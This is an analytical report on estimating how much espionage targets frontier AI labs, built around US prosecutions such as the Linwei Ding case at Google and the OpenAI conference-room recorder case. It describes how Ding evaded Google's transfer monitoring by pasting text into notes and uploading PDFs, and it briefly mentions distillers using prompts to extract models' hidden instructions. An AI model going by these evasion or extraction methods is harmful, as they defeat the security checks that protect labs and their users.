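# Estimating the extent of espionage against AI labs from a handful of public prosecutions

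## What counts as espionage against an AI lab, and what number is wanted

Espionage against AI labs means secretly taking valuable information from companies, or divisions of companies, that develop the most capable ("frontier") AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Chip makers and other suppliers have secrets too, but thefts from them need a separate count. US prosecutors have publicly charged only a handful of people with stealing from AI labs. Some observers treat those cases as the visible part of a large campaign, usually attributed to China, and others treat them as proof that the threat is exaggerated. The two sides disagree about how many thefts took place, a number nobody has observed, and they often mean different things by "theft".

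### What a lab holds, and how it can lose it

The most obvious target is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Weights are a definite set of files, so a lab can keep them on a few servers and guard those.

Training methods are harder to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, covers the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to build. It notes that about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing needed for language models to reach a fixed level of performance. This knowledge is in code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and some of it could be passed on in a short conversation.

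Some labs also design their own chips and data centres, and every lab has plans for what it will train next and on how much hardware. The value of stolen material depends on what the thief can do with it. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, said in Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) that someone who steals a chip maker's secrets still has to build the hardware, while stolen AI code is ready for use almost at once.

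An insider can copy files or remember what they say. An intruder can break in over the network from abroad. Attackers can also get in through a supplier's equipment, its software or its staff's access to the lab's systems. An outsider can use money, threats or friendship to recruit someone who already has access; The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026) describes a US intelligence warning that lists honey traps alongside hacking among China's methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 distinct routes to a lab's training know-how, and the experts they consulted rated the human ones as highly feasible even for weak attackers. A thief can also record conversations. Federal prosecutors allege that a former OpenAI engineer hid a recorder in an executive conference room to capture talk about the company's technology, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference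 Room*.

### The same files, two crimes

In 1996 Congress created two federal crimes for this sort of conduct, economic espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831) and trade secret theft (§ 1832). Both laws protect trade secrets. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) defines a trade secret as information that the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret and that has economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out. The table sets out the text in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* and a rule on approval, which comes from the Justice Department's *Economic Espionage*, a chapter of the manual for federal prosecutors.

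| | Economic espionage (§ 1831) | Trade secret theft (§ 1832) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended or known beneficiary | A foreign government, a body it controls, or its agent | Anyone other than the owner |
| Kind of benefit | Any | Economic |
| Harm to the owner | No need to prove it | The thief must intend it or know of it |
| Link to commerce | No need to prove it | The secret must relate to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce |
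| Acts covered | Taking, copying, knowingly receiving, attempting, conspiring | The same |
| Maximum prison term | 15 years | 10 years |
| Approval | Head of the Justice Department's National Security Division | No such rule |

Suppose an engineer at a fictional lab, Northlight, copies 400 files of training software to a personal account. If she plans to start a company with them, knowing that this will harm Northlight, she has committed trade secret theft, wherever the company will be based. If she plans to give them to a research institute controlled by a foreign ministry, she has committed economic espionage, and probably trade secret theft as well, since the institute stands to gain economically. The download log would be the same in both cases, so only evidence of her purpose, such as messages, payments or a contract, can distinguish them.

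Now suppose she founds her company abroad and hopes city governments there will be among its customers. Is that an intent to benefit a foreign state? The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, depended on much the same question. A jury convicted him of both crimes in January 2026, but the judge threw out the espionage convictions in August for lack of proof that he intended or knew of a benefit to China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

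A conviction for economic espionage would not by itself prove state-directed theft, meaning theft that a government orders, pays for or runs. Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) quotes an earlier ruling by the same judge, Vince Chhabria, who held that § 1831, the economic espionage statute, does not require a foreign government to sponsor or coordinate the theft. The thief's own intent or knowledge is enough, and the benefit to the foreign government may be strategic or reputational. (The point may not be fully settled. A comment attached to the Ninth Circuit's *23.14 Economic Espionage (18 U.S.C. § 1831)*, the model jury instruction for federal courts in California and other western states, recommends using the instruction where there is evidence of government-sponsored or coordinated intelligence activity.) Conversely, prosecutors who suspect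 a state but can't prove the link may still charge plain trade secret theft.

A count of convictions can include cases in which nothing of value left the lab, because for attempt and conspiracy under either section, prosecutors need only show that the defendant reasonably believed the information was a trade secret. It can also miss thefts that fit neither section. The Justice Department's *18 U.S.C. § 1832 Element Four* explains that prosecutors cannot use § 1832 against someone who takes a secret without intending anyone to gain economically. An employee who leaked weights to the public on principle might escape both sections, though perhaps not the computer fraud laws.

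### Four things that people add together

Thefts for a start-up, thefts for a state, distillation and chip smuggling are often counted in one total, presumably because they can all help a Chinese company catch up with an American one. They are also merged in single headlines. When US agencies accused Chinese firms of copying American models in September 2026, CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* (2026) presented the charge as theft of trade secrets, while Rozen and Vicens's *US accuses Chinese AI firms of 'malicious' copying of AI technology* (2026) described copying through distillation.

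A count of thefts from AI labs should include trade secrets stolen for a rival or a start-up, because the lab loses the same files whoever ends up with them, and a foreign company that gets them may pass them on to others. But employees in every industry take secrets to better-paid jobs, so such a theft is weak evidence of a government campaign.

Most people use "espionage" to mean state-directed theft. Every version of the count should include it, but it is also the kind of espionage that outsiders are least able to confirm.

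The count excludes chip smuggling. A smuggler moves hardware to a buyer whom US export rules bar from having it, but no AI lab loses a secret. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* mentions two such matters, charges against a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro over exports to China and the detention of an Nvidia employee in Taiwan. Both are accusations, and neither concerns theft from a lab. The count does include the theft of chip designs from a lab that designs its own chips.

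Whether distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, counts as espionage is contested. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes increasingly sophisticated use of American models' outputs to offset the limits on chips. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argues that this is not theft of a model, because the distiller never gets the weights or the source code. It is probably not trade secret theft either, because the law protects only what the owner keeps secret, and anyone with an account can see a model's ordinary outputs. But a company that runs thousands of fake accounts can learn more than a normal customer could, and some distillers allegedly use prompts that extract hidden instructions. In Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times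 Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, Tishler, a trade secret litigator, says that the legality is unclear and that courts have not explicitly ruled on it. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that China's Commerce Ministry calls the US allegations groundless and distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use.

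Whatever the courts decide, there are two practical reasons to leave distillation out. Labs detect it by studying their customer traffic and detect theft by employees by quite different means, so how often one is detected reveals very little about how often the other is. Distillation would also dominate the total, by an amount that depends entirely on the unit counted. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to three Chinese labs, so the same activity could count as three incidents, 24,000 or 16 million.

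### Counting the same events four ways

Ordinary thefts raise the same problem on a smaller scale. In the first year of a hypothetical two-year history, an engineer at lab A copies files and gives them to two friends, who know where the files came from and use them in a start-up. In the second year, a team of four hackers attacks labs A, B, C and D and steals files from A and B.

| What one counts | First year | Second year | Whole period |
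|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts, successful or not | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Successful thefts | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| People involved | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Labs penetrated | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Someone could truthfully report seven spies, five attacks, three thefts or two victims. The yearly figures in the last row can't be added together, because lab A lost files in both years. The number of labs penetrated is also an awkward measure because there are few frontier labs, so it soon reaches its maximum. Every lab could have lost secrets whether there were a dozen thefts or thousands. Cumulative totals can only rise, so they can't show whether espionage is getting worse.

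Criminal counts are the least useful unit. Ding first faced four, and the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National* later announced fourteen, seven for each of two crimes, though the defendant and the victim were the same.

Different decisions call for different units. A lab's head of security needs to know the chance of a successful theft from that lab in the coming year. A government worried about a rival running a copied model needs to know whether anyone has ever obtained the weights, so one theft may matter as much as fifty. For estimating the extent of espionage, the most workable unit is the successful theft. One person, or one group acting together, taking secret material from one lab counts as one theft, however many files or occasions it involves. Failed attempts are counted separately, and any total needs a stated period.

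### Three definitions, and the cases nobody sees

Even with the unit fixed, it remains to say which thefts qualify. From here on there are three definitions:

- Strict: proven state-directed theft from an AI lab. Proof means a conviction, a guilty plea or a court finding that rests on evidence of a government's direction. A conviction under § 1831 is not enough by itself.
- Middle: charged theft from an AI lab with an alleged foreign link, which may be to a foreign company and need not be to a state.
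- Broad: any charged theft from an AI lab, including one for a domestic rival.

If prosecutors charge the Northlight engineer over a start-up in California, her case is in the broad count only. If the start-up is abroad, her case is also in the middle count. It is in the strict count only if prosecutors also prove that a government commissioned the theft.

These definitions classify the public cases, but the number wanted is the total of all thefts of the same kind, including those never charged or proven. Public cases are not a random sample of these thefts, so estimating the total from them is not simple. The cases people see differ from the ones they don't, and the resulting distortion is called a selection effect. An engineer who downloads thousands of files leaves a log, while one who memorises a method and explains it over dinner leaves almost no evidence. A list of prosecutions will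 therefore make bulk downloading look like the main danger whether or not it is. Investigators' choices can also distort the list, since a group they watch more closely will account for more of the defendants even if its members steal no more often than anyone else.

The raw numbers are so small that a single case can change them substantially. TRAC's *Theft of trade secrets*, from a data centre at Syracuse University, lists six prosecutions under § 1832 across all industries in incomplete figures for fiscal 2026.

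### Who needs the number

People who want tighter security at AI labs need an estimate of how much espionage occurs because the strongest measures are expensive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of protection for training know-how. The lowest two are mostly ordinary good practice, while the highest two, meant for highly capable state adversaries, could require isolated facilities, government-standard vetting of staff and limits on researchers' travel and communication. The RAND team leaves each lab to judge whether those measures are worthwhile. A lab that expected many thefts by ambitious employees and hardly any by states would have good reason to stop at the middle level, with its controls on insiders, but stopping there looks reckless if state-directed theft is common.

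An overestimate is likely to harm staff with family or colleagues in China most, through vetting, travel limits and informal suspicion. Treating the middle count as the strict one makes this worse, because every engineer with a Chinese start-up then looks like an agent of the Chinese state. Chhabria, who later upheld Ding's theft convictions, said at a 2025 hearing that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case had another country been involved, as Law360's *USA v. Ding* records. Advocates for Asian American scientists also point to Anming Hu, a professor whom a judge acquitted in 2021. In Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*, Hu's lawyer said that the FBI, under orders to find Chinese economic espionage, had "concocted a crime where one did not exist". The charges concerned NASA research grants and did not include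 the theft of any secret.

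## Building the list of public cases

Anyone with patience and a little money for court fees can compile the list of public cases. Many documents describe a small number of incidents, so most of the effort goes into working out which announcements, rulings and headlines concern the same theft.

### Where to look

Press releases from the US Justice Department are the easiest place to start, because they are free and usually give the defendant, the victim and the charges. But prosecutors write them, often on the day of a success, and later events can make them outdated. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, from January 2026, quotes an FBI official describing Ding's as the "first-ever conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges". By the end of August the judge had thrown out the economic espionage part of the verdict, but a list based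 on releases alone would still include it.

Each case is best followed on its docket, the court's running record of filings and orders. Ding's case, in the federal court for Northern California, has kept the number 3:24-cr-00141 since the first indictment. The docket also records steps that few people outside the case would hear about. For example, Law360, which tracks the docket, lists a June 2026 order in which the judge denied Ding's request for a new trial, which was based on a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent.

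Searching the news for each lab by name and then tracing every story to a docket is safer than searching court records directly. A search for charges under the two trade secret statutes finds Ding but misses the former OpenAI engineer, whom prosecutors charged with intercepting conversations. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), a blog post summarising the prosecutors' release, reports that the complaint calls the company "Company 1", so searching the court papers for "OpenAI" might miss him too. Blogs are useful for leads, but an entry should rest on court papers or a news agency wherever possible.

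Civil suits are a separate source. A lab can sue a former employee without a prosecutor's involvement, and it has to show only that its account is more likely than not to be true. Suits may therefore reveal thefts that never lead to a criminal case. But a complaint contains only one party's allegations, and many suits settle without the public learning what happened.

Labs sometimes make statements, mostly once a case is public. OpenAI has commented on how sophisticated the recording device in its conference room was. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* reports that a Google vice president thanked the jury after Ding's conviction. Such statements add detail to known cases, but thefts that a lab discovers and keeps secret are missing from the list.

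All these sources are American, so a theft from a lab in London or Hangzhou would appear in other records, if at all. Courts can also seal charges until the police make an arrest, so even a careful list will lag somewhat behind what prosecutors know.

### What to record

Each entry needs three dates: when the theft began, when the lab discovered it, and when prosecutors brought charges. In Ding's case, about nineteen months passed between the first upload and Google's discovery of it, and almost ten more weeks passed before his arrest became public. If delays that long are at all common, many thefts that began in 2025 and 2026 will not be public yet. One case can't establish that they are common, though, and OpenAI found the recording device about two days after someone installed it.

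The entry should also describe what the person took and how the lab noticed the theft. News stories concentrate on the defendant, so how the lab noticed is easy to leave out, but it is the best clue to what sort of theft the list is likely to miss.

The list should identify the alleged beneficiary more precisely than "China" or "Iran", because a person may intend to help a foreign start-up, a state-owned company, a ministry, or only himself, and the three definitions treat these differently. It helps to have separate columns for what prosecutors allege and what a court has found. The last columns give the charges, the outcome, and the date someone last checked them.

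### How one theft turns into several

Each theft counts once, so any later developments belong in the same row. It is easy to get this wrong when working from the public material.

The Justice Department published two releases about Ding's verdict under almost the same title. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* says a jury convicted him "today", while the version from headquarters says "yesterday". The OpenAI case could also be mistaken for two. ABC News ran the Associated Press story of 13 October 2026 as *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), and the agency's story six days later as *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026). Both are about the same man, whom OpenAI fired between the two stories.

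Counts of files are also inconsistent. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports that prosecutors first cited more than 500 files and that the later indictment cited more than 1,000. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports 1,255 documents and an estimated 14,000 pages, while the Justice Department's release on the verdict reports "more than two thousand pages". The Justice Department's figure probably covers the pages that contained trade secrets, and the 14,000 pages probably cover everything Ding copied.

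A single indictment may cover thefts from several labs, in which case it needs a row in the list for each lab. If a lab sues someone whom prosecutors later charge over the same files, the two court cases should share a row, even though they have different case numbers and may be in different courts.

### How Ding took the files

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. He worked on software that helped graphics processors (GPUs, the chips most companies use to train AI) run efficiently in Google's data centres, so he had permission to see much of what he later took. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded confidential material to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023.

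Google monitored and logged certain transfers out of its network. Ding copied text from internal documents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded the PDFs. Prosecutors said this helped him evade immediate detection.

The files described the design of Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, so this was a theft from an AI lab, but the secrets concerned the hardware and software for training models, not model weights.

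Ding had two possible uses for what he copied. In June 2022 the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Beijing company that planned to make software for speeding up AI on GPUs, sent him emails. They indicated that the executive had offered to make him chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and stock. The first email came about three weeks after the first upload, so it is unclear whether anyone in China prompted the copying. Ding spent the following winter in China and joined meetings with Rongshu's investors.

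By the end of May 2023 he had also founded his own company in Shanghai, Zhisuan, which proposed to build software for managing AI supercomputers. He took it to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, and signed over seven per cent of it to an affiliate of the programme in return for investment. That November he sent a Zhisuan chat group a document that mentioned the team's experience with Google's computing platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

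### How Google noticed

Google discovered the theft in two stages, and its inquiry nearly ended after the first. On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account. Google detected this, and on 8 December he told one of its investigators that he wanted the files as evidence of his work at Google. He signed a statement that he had permanently deleted all copies of non-public information from his job. He didn't mention the thousand or more files from the previous year, which Google did not yet know about.

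Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. He resigned on 26 December. On about 29 December, Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing the month before. Prosecutors did not explain in the indictment how Google learned this. Google suspended his access, locked his laptop, searched his network activity history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023.

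Security staff also checked camera footage of the entrance to his building, which showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge in early December. Ding had asked for this so that he would appear to be at work in the United States while he was in China. Google retrieved his laptop and phone on 4 January 2024. The FBI searched his home two days later, the day before his flight, and his cloud accounts a week after that.

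Google had a record of the main theft all along but looked at it only after Ding gave the company another reason to. Its ordinary monitoring caught only the smaller, later upload. If Ding had uploaded nothing more in December and stayed away from the conference, he might well have left the country with the files and never appeared on any list.

### From four counts to a jury's verdict

*Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms* (Tucker, 2024) reports that police arrested Ding in Newark, California, and that the Justice Department announced four counts of trade secret theft on 6 March 2024. In February 2025 a grand jury returned the superseding indictment, which sorted the stolen secrets into seven categories and charged Ding twice for each, once with trade secret theft and once with economic espionage.

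To support the espionage counts, prosecutors pointed to a November 2023 presentation in which the defendant cited Chinese state policies on AI. They also pointed to his December application to a government talent programme in Shanghai, where he wrote that his product would help China reach an international level of computing power. In addition, they had an internal Zhisuan memo, dated 14 December, about selling services to government agencies and universities. The dates mattered a great deal because all this material was from the last weeks of 2023, and the main uploads had ended in May.

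At the trial in January 2026, Ding's lawyers argued that the documents he copied did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret. Lora Krsulich, one of the lawyers, told the jury that "you can be a bad employee" and that the prosecutors and Google were trying to turn the company's rules for employees into criminal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). On 29 January, the jury convicted him on all fourteen counts.

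### Why the judge threw out the espionage counts

Ding's lawyers asked Chhabria to overrule the jury or order a new trial. He refused on 29 June but left open whether the government had proved an intent to benefit China, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

Chhabria's main difficulty was with timing. Prosecutors said at trial that Ding stole the secrets by uploading them between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from the following autumn. At a hearing covered by Courthouse News, Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to conclude beyond a reasonable doubt that Ding already had that purpose when he was uploading files in the spring.

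Prosecutors replied that a reasonable jury could find that Ding had planned to work with the state as early as May 2022 and carried out the plan later. They also pointed to December 2023, when he downloaded the stolen files from his cloud account to his laptop. By then there was much stronger evidence of his interest in the Chinese state, and prosecutors argued that the uploads and the download were parts of one continuing crime. Chhabria doubted this. He said that the theft was complete in April and that prosecutors had never told the jury that Ding committed a theft in December. Grant Fondo, for the defence, said that the government "could have cured it with a few sentences" at trial.

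On 20 August the judge acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as finding no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China had ties to the government, or that Ding meant to hand the secrets to anyone in it. He thought the evidence suggested at most that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him as calling the scheme "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Adams and Brown, two lawyers in private practice, conclude in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (2026) that a defendant's ineptitude, as well as timing, can undermine proof of an intent to benefit a foreign state.

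The acquittal is some reason to doubt that a government was behind the theft. Prosecutors did not need to show that a government had sponsored it, only that Ding intended or knew that it would benefit one, and they could not prove even that. The judge's account of the evidence includes nothing close to an official asking Ding for the files or paying him to take them. Still, an acquittal means only that the proof fell short of the criminal standard. The ruling also rested partly on the timing problem, which was partly the prosecutors' own doing, and a differently argued case might have survived.

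### Sentence, sanctions and appeals

The seven theft convictions stood. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts the fine at $2,500, while Business Today puts it at $25,000. One figure presumably has a misplaced zero. The fine doesn't affect the count of cases, but it should stay marked as uncertain until someone checks it against the written judgment.

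In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities in Ding's business network (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). The sanctions don't change the number of thefts. They also don't establish the link to the Chinese government that prosecutors had failed to prove, since the State Department can impose sanctions without convincing a jury.

MLex reported when the sanctions came out that Ding is appealing his conviction. An appeal by the government remains unconfirmed. The Next Web reported in August that prosecutors can appeal an acquittal of this kind, but that the Justice Department had not said whether it would.

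### A recorder in a conference room

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper, and its contents were encrypted. Federal prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. They say cameras recorded him near the room, which he was not authorised to enter, on several dates before the discovery. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the complaint, they also say he entered the room on 5 October and appeared to look behind the television. They say security staff found a similar device that day in a bag with his wallet and identity card. Agents arrested him on 9 October.

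In a memo asking the court to keep the defendant in custody, prosecutors wrote that he was in "frequent communication" with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had repeatedly tried to recruit him to a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia. They say that after his arrest, a Saudi military official booked and paid for travel out of the country for the defendant's wife and son. But according to ABC News, they have not said what he might have wanted the recordings for. The alleged contacts would fit a plan to spy for a state, a plan to bring something valuable to a new employer, or an ordinary job offer that had nothing to do with the device.

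His lawyers have asked the public to withhold judgment. They dispute that he was about to flee, and say that he bought his family's tickets for paternity leave more than two weeks before the alleged installation and had a US citizenship interview scheduled for November. The judge still kept him in custody, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. He is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, and is presumed innocent.

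Prosecutors can bring this charge over an attempt, so the charge alone doesn't show that anything was stolen. The device was in the room for about two days before OpenAI had it, and there is no public allegation that a recording reached anyone else. The case therefore counts as an attempt for now, and should be moved to the completed thefts if prosecutors allege that someone received the recordings.

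### Files allegedly sent to Iran, and a civil suit

In 2026 prosecutors also charged a group of engineers over Google files that allegedly went to Iran. The case has an alleged foreign link, but it is less clear that it concerns an AI lab, because Google also makes phones, browsers and many other products. If the files were about the chips and data centres that train Gemini, the case is of the same kind as Ding's. Otherwise, it belongs in a separate count with the chip makers.

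The remaining entry is a 2025 suit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that Xuechen Li, a former engineer, took its trade secrets. The allegations are xAI's own, and a civil suit cannot produce a conviction. The suit makes the incident a public case, but all except one of the counting methods in the table below require a criminal charge. A criminal investigation alone would not meet that requirement, because it can end without charges.

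All the people on the list are engineers, and most had access to at least some of their employer's secrets through their work. None is an outside hacker, although an intruder got into OpenAI's systems in 2023. Labs presumably find it easier to identify an employee than someone who broke in over the network from abroad, so the absence of hackers from the list is poor evidence that they are rare.

### The count in December 2026

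The table applies the three definitions to these four entries. "0 or 1" marks a case whose inclusion depends on whether the files came from the AI side of Google. The attempted theft is on a separate line so that readers don't mistake it for a completed one.

| Case | Position | Strict | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding (Google) | Convicted of theft, acquitted of economic espionage; appealing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
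| Engineers accused over files sent to Iran (Google) | Charged | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Alfozan (OpenAI) | Charged with interception; counted as an attempt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Li (xAI) | Civil suit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Thefts** | | **0** | **1 or 2** | **1 or 2** |
| Thefts and attempts | | 0 | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| The same, with the civil suit | | 0 | 2 or 3 | 3 or 4 |

The middle and broad counts of charged cases are equal because every criminal case on the list has an alleged foreign link. That could mean people rarely steal from one American lab to help another, but it could equally mean that such thefts end with a lawsuit or with the employee being quietly fired. Both counts also include charged cases whatever the jury decides, so they measure allegations rather than proven thefts. Ding's is the best established of the thefts in the table.

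The August ruling did not change the strict count, which was already zero because the jury never had to decide whether a government had directed the theft. For the same reason, the strict count would stay at zero if an appeals court restored the espionage convictions, though the looser count would return to one. Many people would naturally have taken the January verdict as proof of Chinese state espionage against an AI lab, as the Justice Department encouraged them to, and so would have put the strict count at one from 29 January 2026 until 20 August.

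## How a theft becomes a public charge, and where cases drop out

Before a theft from an AI lab can appear on a list of prosecutions, someone has to notice it, realise that it is serious and report it to the authorities. Investigators then have to take the case on, find admissible evidence, and tie the theft to a person whom prosecutors can charge. Finally, the charge has to become public. The probability of a public charge, p, is the chance that a theft passes all of these steps. The same list of cases would imply about 250 times as many thefts if p is one in five hundred as it would if p is one in two.

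### What monitoring catches

Monitoring software mostly flags unusual movements of data, such as a very large upload or a transfer to a personal account. It has a good chance of catching someone who copies thousands of files in a week, though Google's software did not flag Ding's main uploads.

Monitoring software cannot detect an engineer who memorises a training method and takes it to her next employer. Her old colleagues might become suspicious if the new employer's models suddenly improved, but other researchers could have found the same method independently.

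The traces that patient intruders leave look like ordinary work. Suppose hackers steal the password of an engineer at the fictional lab Northlight and use it to read twenty documents a day, all of which she is allowed to read. No single day would stand out. By the time anyone has a reason to check, Northlight may have deleted the logs from the first few months.

Some employees don't know that they are giving secrets away. In a video summarised by the law firm Steptoe, Roman Rozhavsky, the head of the FBI's counterintelligence division, describes foreign intelligence officers who use AI-made personas to pose as online consultancies. They first ask for something harmless, such as a research paper, and only later for company secrets. Rozhavsky also describes people abroad who take remote jobs at American companies, often under stolen identities and with accomplices in the United States who hide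 the workers' location.

Even when the software raises an alert, security staff have to decide whether it matters. Most alerts presumably have innocent explanations, and a thief will offer one, as Ding did. A lab may also know that an intruder got into a system but not know what he read or whether it would help anyone.

### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

OpenAI noticed one theft and discussed it at the highest level of the company, but did not report it. A hacker got into an online forum that employees used for confidential discussions and took details of the design of OpenAI's technology from their posts. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and keeps its models, so there is no suggestion that model weights were taken. The New York Times revealed this on 4 July 2024, relying on anonymous sources (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was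 Hacked*).

OpenAI executives told staff about the breach at a company-wide meeting in April 2023, and also told the board. They decided against telling the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024) explains that they did not see a threat to national security because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

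After the story came out, a spokesperson told Jackson that OpenAI had "identified and fixed the underlying issue" and had informed its board and employees the year before. This confirmation makes the intrusion a public case, but nobody has publicly faced charges over it, so it isn't included in the strict, middle or broad count.

OpenAI's executives may have been right that the hacker did not work for a government, but none of their evidence is public. Establishing whether a hacker works for a government is one of the main purposes of an investigation, and an intelligence service would try to look like a private individual. The FBI can compare the traces of one intrusion with those from other victims and get court orders for records held by internet companies. OpenAI could do much less alone. The belief that no state was involved made the matter less urgent, but breaking into a company's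 systems is normally a crime whoever does it.

OpenAI may have had a second serious incident that year. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) reports that the forum breach led Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an employee, to warn the board in a memo that the company was doing too little to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. But in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that he wrote the memo and showed it to colleagues first, and that "a major security incident occurred" a few weeks later, which prompted him to send it to some board members. He did not name the incident, and a footnote to the transcript says only that an item previously linked there was not the one he meant. He could have meant the forum breach or an incident that has never been made public.

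Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports his claim that the personnel department formally warned him for going to the board, and that OpenAI fired him months later, giving the memo as a major reason. OpenAI told the New York Times that the dismissal was not connected with the memo. If his account is right, other employees had a reason to keep similar worries to themselves, and a theft that staff hesitate to raise internally is unlikely to reach the FBI.

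OpenAI was more open about an attack that failed. In October 2024 it announced that a suspected China-based group, SweetSpecter, had sent its staff emails with malware attached, disguised as requests for customer support. The company said its security controls had stopped the emails from reaching corporate inboxes (Fortune, 2024). The public heard about this attack from OpenAI within months, but heard about the successful one from anonymous sources, more than a year after staff did. Two incidents don't establish a pattern, but companies have an obvious reason to prefer publicising the attacks they stop.

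### Reasons to keep quiet

A lab that discloses a theft may worry customers who have trusted it with their data and investors who have paid for a technical lead that a competitor might now share. Once it calls the FBI, agents will want staff time and access to devices, and prosecutors, not the lab, will decide whether and when to announce a charge. American breach-reporting laws mostly cover personal data, so a lab that has lost only its own know-how may not have to tell anyone.

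A trial could also expose the secret itself. Prosecutors have to prove that the stolen material was a trade secret, which means describing it to a jury while the defence argues, as Ding's lawyers did, that it was not. Federal law requires judges to protect confidentiality in these cases and lets the owner explain under seal why something should stay secret, but the defendant's lawyers and experts still have to see much of the material. They can also examine the lab's security in detail, to argue that it fell short of the reasonable measures the law requires. A lab with careless security therefore has more to fear from a trial, and it probably also loses more secrets.

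A lab can respond more quietly by firing the employee, demanding the files back, or threatening to sue and then settling. Steptoe describes a significant rise in civil trade secret cases as companies turn to the courts to protect their technology. But the FBI can search a home and seize devices, which a company can't do itself, and Rozhavsky says federal agents are ready to work with companies. A lab that has just discovered that an employee has a large number of its files and a ticket abroad has good reason to call the FBI.

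The OpenAI case shows that an AI lab can stay silent about a theft, but nobody has published a figure for how often this happens. If executives at other labs reason as OpenAI's did, they report thefts with a suspected foreign link and deal with the rest privately. That would help explain why every criminal case on the list has an alleged foreign link.

### Whether investigators have the time

The FBI has to decide which reports to pursue, and it may now have fewer people to do so. On 6 October 2026 Ryan Lucas of NPR, citing five anonymous sources, reported that counterintelligence squads in many of the bureau's 56 field offices had only 50 to 60 per cent of their posts filled. Raw Story's *Patel's FBI makes 'terrifying' cuts as agency shifts to Trump midterm vows* (2026), which retells NPR's report, adds that several offices had halved the number of squads doing this work. The bureau's leaders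 had made clear that violent crime, gangs and illegal immigration came first, and the heads of field offices left counterintelligence posts empty, though Kash Patel, the FBI's director, had not specifically ordered the cuts. The loss of analysts had made it harder to open new investigations and to make sense of evidence.

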